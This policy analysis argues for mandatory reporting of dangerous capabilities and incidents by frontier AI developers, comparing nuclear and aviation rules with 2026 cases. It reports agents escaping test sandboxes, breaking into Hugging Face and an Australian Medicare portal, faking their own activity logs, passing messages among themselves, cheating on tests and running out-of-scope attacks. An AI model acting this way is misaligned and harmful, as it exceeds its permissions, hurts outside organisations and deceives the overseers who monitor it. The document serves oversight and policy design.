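Under a general test, a developer would report any capability or behaviour that could greatly reduce the protection of the public. The test would cover new failures as well as old ones, and a model's knowledge as well as its actions. It would not depend on the developer's policy, so rewriting the policy would not remove the duty.

A definition of a reportable defect that includes any potential for serious harm might cover too much. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, explains that the monitor included Astra's launch because the model could cause serious harm, although nobody had reported any. This explanation is not an official OECD view. Every very capable model could meet a test that broad.

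The test might also cover too little, because it does not specify what to compare the model with. A nuclear engineer can compare a plant with a faulty pump to the same plant with a working one. An AI developer could compare its model with a world without AI, or with its competitors' models. In its discussion of novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic said it did not think a hostile state was more likely to gain access to Mythos 5's unprotected capabilities than to those of other models on the market. If a law allowed that comparison, each company could excuse its model by pointing to the others, even as all of them became more dangerous.

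Fixing the baseline at a set date would prevent this. *Common Elements* quotes one of the biological thresholds in OpenAI's policy, which measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's 2026 model cannot raise the baseline.

The developer would still decide, at least at first, whether a defect is reportable. Boeing applied a general test of safety to the MD-11's bearings in 2007 and reached the wrong conclusion.

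### Which date would start the clock for Astra?

OpenAI's conclusions about Astra became firmer over several weeks in 2026, which gives at least four possible starting dates.

| Date | What OpenAI had found | What might start then |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Several days of tests showed significant advances in hacking | The evaluation period in Part 21, once somebody completed a document identifying the problem |
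| 6 August | It could not rule out Critical capability | A deadline that runs from reasonable suspicion |
| 18 August | It had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical | Nothing new, though a duty to send updates might apply |
| 1 September | It believed that Astra was Critical | The 24 hours in 21.3, which run from the company's determination |

If the nuclear deadlines had applied and the first document was complete on 6 August, OpenAI could have had until 5 October to finish its evaluation. It reached its conclusion by 1 September. If a responsible officer learned of the conclusion that day, OpenAI would have had to notify the regulator by 3 September, the day it began deploying the model. A 24-hour deadline from the same conclusion would have required notice only one day earlier.

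The best starting date is probably 6 August. OpenAI was still uncertain, but it took the possibility seriously enough to pause some internal work on Astra by the next day. It could have filed a short notice at that point describing what it suspected and what it was doing about it, then followed up with a full report.

A reporting duty that begins only with a firm conclusion might also never take effect. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so the company treats Mythos 5 as having passed the threshold and applies the safeguards. This is sensible, but it means the company may never need to make a formal finding. The law could therefore start the reporting period when a developer first takes precautions on the assumption that a model may have reached a threshold.

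Individual test results could also trigger a report. Between August and September, Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, software that runs code inside web browsers. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of an operating system. A list of triggers that included "a working attack on a previously unknown flaw in widely used software" would have required a report after the first such result, whatever OpenAI thought about its threshold.

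Evidence from after the release also supports OpenAI's decision to put Astra one category above the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated "High". In December, Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because no human defenders were watching and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

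A report limited to Critical models would have left out Sol, one of the two models behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Sol's hacking ability was below the Critical threshold but still enough to do harm once the agents left their test environment.

### A hazard below the threshold

Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5 is harder to classify. A model crosses CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. In the system card of 9 June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold but did not cross it. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

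The strongest evidence came from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary strain of a fungus that attacks rice. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

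Six teams are too few to prove much, and Anthropic had reasons for caution. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans containing mistakes it had already identified. Anthropic also could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

If a law relied only on the developer's thresholds, Anthropic would have had nothing to report. The finding probably wouldn't have been on a list of reportable occurrences either, since nobody had made a weapon. It would probably have met a general hazard test, because serious help to a capable group of attackers is dangerous even if the group still needs its own experts.

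The result also depends on whose threshold applies. In the policies that *Common Elements* quotes, Microsoft rates a model "high" if the model gives an expert meaningful help in developing and delivering a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 seems to fit that threshold. It also looks closer to a threshold in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy than to the current one. The earlier threshold covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, including by speeding up existing work. Anthropic could have had good reasons for changing the wording, and it published its concerns about Mythos 5 anyway. But a regulator relying on the current threshold alone would not have received those concerns.

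The two companies also handled doubt differently. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the higher level, while Anthropic judged that its model fell below it. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell below it. A law could remove the choice of how to treat doubt by requiring a report unless the developer had good evidence that the model was below the threshold.

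Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with filters that block dangerous biological requests. It should judge the hazard without those filters and describe them in the report as its corrective action. The company could argue that the filters cured the defect, but it also thought that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

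### How often must a model misbehave?

An AI model may behave well in one run and badly in the next, even with identical instructions, whereas a seal made from the wrong rubber will leak whenever it gets hot enough. In September 2026 AISI published results from a simulated security test in which some models attacked software outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

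A law might require developers to report behaviour that occurs above a certain frequency, say 10 percent. On these figures, OpenAI would have had to report Astra but not Sol. But when OpenAI itself gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

In a third set of results, from a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, gives the numbers as 34 and 73. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol.

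Astra's rate of misbehaviour was therefore zero, less than a tenth of one percent or almost 30 percent, depending on the test. These tests measured different things, so the figures do not contradict one another. But a percentage in a law would mean little unless the law also specified the test, because a developer could otherwise choose an easy one.

A low limit could also make every model reportable. AISI tested five models for cheating in hacking exercises, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates between 7.8 and 14.1 percent. A 5 percent limit would have required reports on all five models, and a 10 percent limit on three.

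Even a very low failure rate can be dangerous when people use a model heavily. Suppose a model attacks an outside system in one of every thousand tasks, on average. A developer that ran 500 tests would have about a 61 percent chance of seeing no attacks (0.999^500). If customers then gave the model a million tasks, it would attack about a thousand times.

Aviation rules deal with this by requiring the most serious failures to be the rarest. For the most serious AI behaviour, such as attacking outside systems or disabling monitoring, a single confirmed case should probably be reportable. For less serious misbehaviour, a marked increase from one model to the next on the same test would be more informative than a fixed percentage. Astra's rate in AISI's simulation was more than four times Sol's, a difference that would be worth reporting even if nobody knew what rate to expect in real use.

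Astra could well behave differently in real use. AISI thought the main limitation of its results was that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response. Astra also often asked permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI still thought it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, so a developer with similar results should not be able to dismiss them just because no real system was involved.

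### Published proposals

In 2024 Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report the results of all their safety assessments, along with near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. Their examples of these capabilities included hacking, weapons development, deception, power-seeking and long-term planning. Independent experts would also receive this information, but a developer would see other companies' reports only if it contributed its own.

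The proposal set no minimum level of danger. Part of it is also already out of date, because evidence of long-term planning is now too common among leading models to distinguish the dangerous ones. For example, when AISI tested Astra on the simulated company network, a typical successful attack lasted more than 42 hours.

More recent work pays more attention to where to set the threshold. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice, as quoted in *Common Elements*, asks companies to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. This ensures that a company always has another level to watch for, though it still defines the levels itself.

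Arnold and Llerena instead propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. They suggest including unexpected findings, advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would also include the theft of a model and loss of control even when no harm followed. Regulators could revise the categories, since an event that is alarming in 2026 may be well understood two years later.

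However, a developer could claim to have expected almost anything. The test would work better if developers had to write down their predictions before training, so that officials could compare them with the results.

### A sample definition

The following definition is only an illustration and comes from no existing law or proposal. It combines the three baselines.

A reportable defect is any capability or behaviour of a frontier model, whether or not the developer intended it or has released the model, that meets at least one of these conditions:

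1. The developer cannot rule out, on good evidence, that the model has reached a danger threshold in the safety policy that was in force when training began.
2. In at least one confirmed case, the model has entered or tried to enter a computer system without the owner's consent, concealed its actions from the people overseeing it, or tried to copy its weights to an unapproved location. Cases in a simulation count if the same act would qualify in the real world.
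3. Without its safeguards, the model could materially help someone to kill many people or disable essential services, compared with the tools available in 2021.

Astra would have met the first condition on 6 August. Astra and Sol would both have met the second because of AISI's simulation, and Mythos 5 would probably have met the third.

The first condition rewards companies with vague policies. A developer could set very high thresholds before training or leave out a subject altogether. For example, Google DeepMind's policy covers harmful manipulation of people, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's did not list it when METR compared the policies in 2025.

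The second could produce many reports, because testers deliberately tempt models to misbehave. The regulator could let a developer treat repeated cases of the same behaviour as one defect. But as the MD-11's bearings showed, each new case would need at least a brief check for anything that contradicted the original evaluation.

The third depends on the word "materially", which leaves as much to the developer's judgement as "major reduction" does in Part 21. Its fixed date will also become less useful as models improve. Nearly all of them may come to offer far more help than the tools of 2021, and the regulator would then have to choose a later date or accept a report on every new model.

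## What would the two duties have required in the AI incidents of 2026?

When OpenAI worked out in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it told the company the same day, sooner than either the nuclear or the aviation rule would have required. But after learning in August that another of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, it took about four weeks to tell the government. The nuclear deadlines would have allowed longer. The aviation rule would have required notice the next day, but only if OpenAI had already determined that the incident was reportable. State AI laws probably did not require a report of either incident.

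Even if Part 21 and 21.3 applied to AI, their current wording would not cover these incidents, because the agents ran mainly on models that OpenAI kept for internal use. The calculations below assume that a law had extended both duties to such models and made both incidents reportable.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI published a technical report on the same day, 26 August, with a timeline that begins well before the attack.

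| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents got internet access that they were not supposed to have, and an OpenAI team noticed at around this time |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, opened a security incident and took the system offline |
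| 6 July | OpenAI told the maker of the system's software about the flaw that the agents had used |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the breach had affected its own data |
| 19 July | Another security alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
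| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which AI model the attacker had used. The company learned which one four days later.

The dates from 16 July onwards are well supported, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI (2026) published accounts at the time. The evidence for the earlier warning signs comes mainly from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings it had missed, though it could have left some out.

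### When the reporting period would have started

If OpenAI documented its discovery on Monday 20 July, Part 21 would have given it until Friday 18 September to evaluate the problem. It would have had five more working days, until 25 September, to tell a director or responsible officer. It could then have waited until Sunday 27 September, 76 days after the attack ended, to notify the regulator. A full written report would have been due on 25 October.

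Under the 24-hour rule, a determination on 20 July would have required a report by 21 July, the day OpenAI made its announcement. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's technical report came out two months before the written report would have been due. If the reporting period began on 20 July, neither duty would have made OpenAI act much sooner than it did.

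But OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, and any of them could have been the starting point.

| Start of the reporting period | First notice under Part 21, if OpenAI used all the time | Notice under the 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 26 May | Sunday 2 August | Wednesday 27 May |
| Saturday 27 June | Friday 4 September | Monday 29 June |
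| Sunday 5 July | Sunday 13 September | Monday 6 July |
| Monday 20 July | Sunday 27 September | Tuesday 21 July |

(The 24-hour rule allows a report due on a Sunday to wait until Monday. The date of 13 September allows for the Labor Day holiday.)

Even with the earliest start, the outer time limits in Part 21 would not have required a notice until 20 days after the attack ended. But OpenAI could hardly have claimed to need that long, because Part 21 requires a company to finish its evaluation as soon as practicable. Responders found the compromised system on 5 July and took it offline within a day.

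OpenAI could have complied with the 24-hour rule without reporting anything until 21 July, although the rule looks much better in the table, where three of the four dates fall before the attack. The reporting period starts only when the company determines that a fault is reportable, and OpenAI does not seem to have determined this on any of the three earlier dates. On 27 June its staff thought the test could continue. Even on 5 July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know that agents had been leaving messages for one another, or why this mattered.

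Part 21's evaluation period starts with the first document that identifies the problem, whatever the staff conclude about it. The security incident that responders opened on 5 July would probably have started that period. OpenAI would then have had to evaluate the agents' behaviour formally, and could not have relied on an on-call employee's judgement that the test was safe to continue. Babcock & Wilcox's staff relied on the same kind of informal judgement about Dunn's warning in 1978.

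A better rule for this incident would combine the starting point in Part 21 with a much shorter deadline. If a 72-hour deadline for a preliminary notice had started on 5 July, the regulator would have received the notice by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent got past the controls on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. These contained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

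Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach during a review in August. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament on 23 November, this review covered billions of training and test runs, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. (The figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The actual interval was about 83 days.)

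If the document recording the breach was complete on Wednesday 12 August, the two rules would have given these dates.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| 24-hour rule: report to the regulator | Thursday 13 August |
| Part 21: finish the evaluation | Sunday 11 October |
| Part 21: tell a director or officer | Monday 19 October, because 12 October is a federal holiday |
| Part 21: first notice to the regulator | Wednesday 21 October |

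OpenAI's email came four weeks after the 24-hour deadline for aircraft manufacturers but almost six weeks before the last date allowed under Part 21, the nuclear rule. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long", so he would presumably have found the nuclear deadlines unacceptable.

Whether OpenAI would have broken the 24-hour rule also depends on when it decided that the breach was reportable. If it did not decide this until 9 September, its email would have been on time. OpenAI said it spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post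 on an anonymous blog. The FAA rejected a similar approach in 1970, when manufacturers asked to solve problems before reporting them.

Neither rule would have helped during the 55 days from 18 June to 12 August, when OpenAI does not seem to have known about the breach. Those 55 days were about two-thirds of the total delay. A shorter reporting deadline cannot reduce that part, but a duty to monitor agents during tests might.

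OpenAI also sent the email to the wrong place, a public inbox for tips about security flaws. Staff checked it once a day, so nobody read the message until the afternoon of 11 September. The national cyber security agency heard about it on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute on 19 September. The NRC avoids this problem by taking reports on a round-the-clock telephone line. Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said incident reports should be timely, complete and properly addressed and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

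A report under an American law would first have gone to an American regulator, which would then have had to warn Australia. An AI regulator might need agreements like those the FAA has with other countries' aviation authorities.

### Did the state laws require a report?

Only California's law was in force during these incidents. If both had been reportable under it, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report them, until 4 August for the Hugging Face attack and 27 August for the Medicare breach. Under the 72-hour limit in the New York and Illinois laws, the deadlines would have been 23 July and 15 August.

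But Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the Hugging Face attack arguably fell outside all four categories of critical safety incident. Three require injury, death or catastrophic damage, and none was reported. The remaining category, deception of the developer, has three elements, and an incident must meet all of them.

The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met this test by evading OpenAI's restrictions and trying to pass with stolen answers. But the agents might just have been using every available means to solve the task, and at the time outsiders did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This makes deception much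 easier to argue, because people monitor agents through such logs.

The incident must also have happened "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED interpreted the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagreed, because the test was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. If the law excluded every incident that happened during a hacking test, developers would not have to report deception in the tests where it may be most dangerous.

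Finally, the model must have acted in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy, since the attack caused limited financial loss and was far from a catastrophe. But the law requires increased risk, not actual damage, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it implied that the hacking abilities seen in tests also applied in the real world.

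But the law seems to require that the deception itself demonstrate the risk. The break-in was alarming because of the agents' skill and willingness to attack an outside company, and the agents could have shown both without faking a log. On the public evidence so far, the first two elements are probably met, but the last is still doubtful.

California took the view that no report was required because the attack did not meet the threshold in the state's AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, September 2026). Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed that bill.

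The Medicare breach is an easier case, and California's law almost certainly did not require OpenAI to report it. Nobody was hurt, and although the agent got around the website's controls, there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. Opening files of aggregate health statistics is also weak evidence of a catastrophic risk.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address the 55 days when OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach. But the passage Engadget quotes concerns monitoring, and a developer could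 monitor its models well without telling anyone what it found. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### What could other developers have learned?

OpenAI did send one warning before the attack. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the software in the compromised system, about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. This resembled a defect report, but the defect was in JFrog's product. OpenAI blocked that route to the internet and rebuilt the system, but less than two days later agents found another.

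The more lasting fault was that some agents, when they could not finish a task within their limits, looked for a way past those limits and shared what they found. A defect report would have described this behaviour, and Part 21 would also have required OpenAI to list the affected products and its corrective action. The affected products might have included more than one model. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, took control of part of OpenAI's own network. Six days later, OpenAI stopped using the main research model from the July attack and other models derived from it.

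Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers known to have had such failures when KQED published its article that month. KQED warned that other companies might have had failures they had not reported, and by September Meta and Google had disclosed test breaches too.

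These companies all test models for hacking ability and rely on isolation to keep those tests safe, although their models have different weights and so do not share a defect the way two valves with stems from the same bad alloy do. If a regulator had circulated a short notice on 6 July, other developers could have checked their own isolation and searched their records for similar behaviour. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through that kind of search, after learning from the Hugging Face attack what to look for.

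A notice on 6 July would not have prevented earlier breaches, and it would have given other developers only five days to act before the attack on Hugging Face. They already had some warning. In April, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message. It did so, then went further and found a way to reach the wider internet. From the notice, developers would also have learned that agents might do this in routine tests without anyone asking them to.

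Voluntary disclosure did not reliably provide this information. In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such behaviour. The company promised to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within 12. But incidents affecting another organisation go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach would both have gone on that track.

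## Would a reporting duty discourage testing or produce poor reports?

A reporting duty would give AI developers a reason to test less if it covered only the dangers they found. A law could remove much of that reason by requiring certain tests. Critics also worry that companies would delay their reports, send too many or reveal secrets in them, and that officials would use the reports to punish the companies. Nuclear and aviation regulators have faced most of these problems and found partial remedies. It is harder to answer the objection that no US agency could do much with a report about an unreleased model.

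### The incentive not to look

Suppose a developer could spend two weeks testing whether its new model can help someone make a biological weapon. A reassuring result would gain the company little, but an alarming one would require it to file a report that may delay the release and later turn up in court. If the company skips the test, it has nothing to report. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, conceded in 2024 that a legal duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously.

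Companies may also avoid writing problems down. Under Part 21, the deadlines don't start until a supplier documents the problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that lawyers commonly warn companies against recording dangers in writing. It proposes requiring developers to keep such records and open them to outside scrutiny, so that the public and the courts could judge how well each company managed its risks.

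Arnold and Llerena see a similar flaw in laws that require a report only when a company has carried out a risk assessment. Unless the law sets minimum requirements for the assessment, the company gains by doing it badly or not at all. The state laws on internal use are open to this criticism, because developers largely choose their own tests.

Part 21 requires a supplier to evaluate every deviation it finds, and the NRC fined Babcock & Wilcox mainly for failing to evaluate. But the supplier usually finds deviations through tests required by its contract or the NRC's quality rules, not by Part 21. An AI law would therefore need to require both a minimum set of tests and an evaluation of worrying results.

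Developers themselves have proposed something like this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would require frontier developers to test their models, publish a summary of the results and engage at least one independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wants qualified third parties to test for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

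OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law also includes evaluations of severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint leaves out earlier steps on which its main requirements depend. For instance, somebody would have to write the compulsory tests and replace them as models improved. Kwon and Casper add that companies might train their models to pass the tests.

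Even good compulsory tests would not encourage a developer to do more than the minimum. If the law required ten tests and an engineer thought of an eleventh, her managers might prefer not to know the result. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine their reports and remove company names, so the government learns of a problem without punishing the company that looked for it.

There is little direct evidence of how strongly a reporting duty would discourage testing. The 2023 executive order on test results did not last long enough to provide much. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published alarming test results that they could have kept private, so the risk of bad publicity did not stop them from testing. But a legal duty could expose them to more than bad publicity, and less cautious companies might behave differently.

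### Who decides that there is something to report?

Boeing had reports of broken bearings but judged that the breaks did not endanger flight. An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake, or delay deciding whether a defect is dangerous to avoid having to report it.

The state laws also let a developer set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company counts each change as minor, it need not disclose anything until its next quarterly summary. Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither California nor New York defines "extensively".

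A law could require developers to log every change, test and incident, and let inspectors compare the log with the developers' reports. The NRC can similarly compare a supplier's test results with the supplier's evaluation. Kwon and Casper also mention making executives personally liable for knowingly misrepresenting what an internal model can do. This would go further than Part 21, which fines directors and officers for failing to notify.

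If outside evaluators also had a duty to report, a developer could not prevent a report simply by declining to reach a conclusion. Under Part 21, a laboratory that tests safety parts may already have to notify the NRC itself. But developers would be less willing to admit evaluators who had to report on them, unless the law also made access compulsory.

Legislators have so far been reluctant to require outside evaluators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine AI laws and proposals, reports that New York's legislature removed the requirement after fierce opposition, and that California's added it in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Illinois kept it. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, endorsed the Illinois bill. AVERI argues that an audit is credible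 only if the auditors have deep and secure access to information the company does not publish.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limits |
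|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Examine the company's risks, incidents and practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it may interview |
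| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, which is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

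METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

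OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced the other four arrangements in the table. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access was nothing like an employee's. He also noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

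Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something it cannot confirm independently, Apollo can publish it only with a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can say so.

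Money may compromise an evaluator's independence too. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to be its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

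All of these arrangements are voluntary. An evaluator that finds a dangerous capability can tell the company and perhaps, after redactions, the public. No US law requires the evaluator to tell a regulator.

### Employees who report dangers

An employee may notice a danger that an evaluator misses, or know that managers have ignored it. Federal law protects nuclear and aviation workers from retaliation when they raise safety concerns. California and Illinois give similar protection to some employees of AI developers. California also requires large developers to send monthly updates on the company's investigation to an employee who uses the internal reporting channel.

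In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

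The public evidence does not show who is right. California's protection covers reports to certain authorities or through the proper internal channels, so it would probably not protect someone who took the same concern to a private evaluator. If evaluators are to check what a developer reports, a law should also protect employees who bring concerns to them.

### Too many reports

The FAA used to require aircraft repair stations to report any "serious" failure, malfunction or defect, but a new rule it published in August 2014 left out the word "serious". Repair stations would have had to report almost everything that arrived, because customers send in faulty parts.

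Eight trade associations petitioned the FAA on 22 September, and more than 40 industry members sent supporting comments, according to General Aviation News' *‘Serious’ victory for repair stations* (2014). ARSA, the repair stations' association, said the mistake would have imposed heavy costs on businesses and inspectors without improving safety. ARSA had an obvious interest in fewer reports, but the FAA accepted the correction and announced on 7 November, three days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would restore the word "serious".

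AI developers' test teams are in a similar position to repair stations, because they deliberately look for bad behaviour. A model may break into a simulated network hundreds of times in one hacking test, and reporting each success would be useless. The law could instead require one report when a model first shows a new ability, or when it attacks something outside the test. Limiting the duty to "serious" behaviour would also reduce the number of reports, but each developer would then decide what was serious.

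The number of reports is unlikely to be the main difficulty. If six developers each filed 200 reports a year, the regulator would receive 1,200, compared with the roughly 4,000 that the FAA gets from Boeing alone. In the nuclear industry, the 2011 audit found too few reports.

But a single AI report could take far longer to check. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, as saying that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team had six days at OpenAI's offices. A regulator might have less time and several such cases to check at once.

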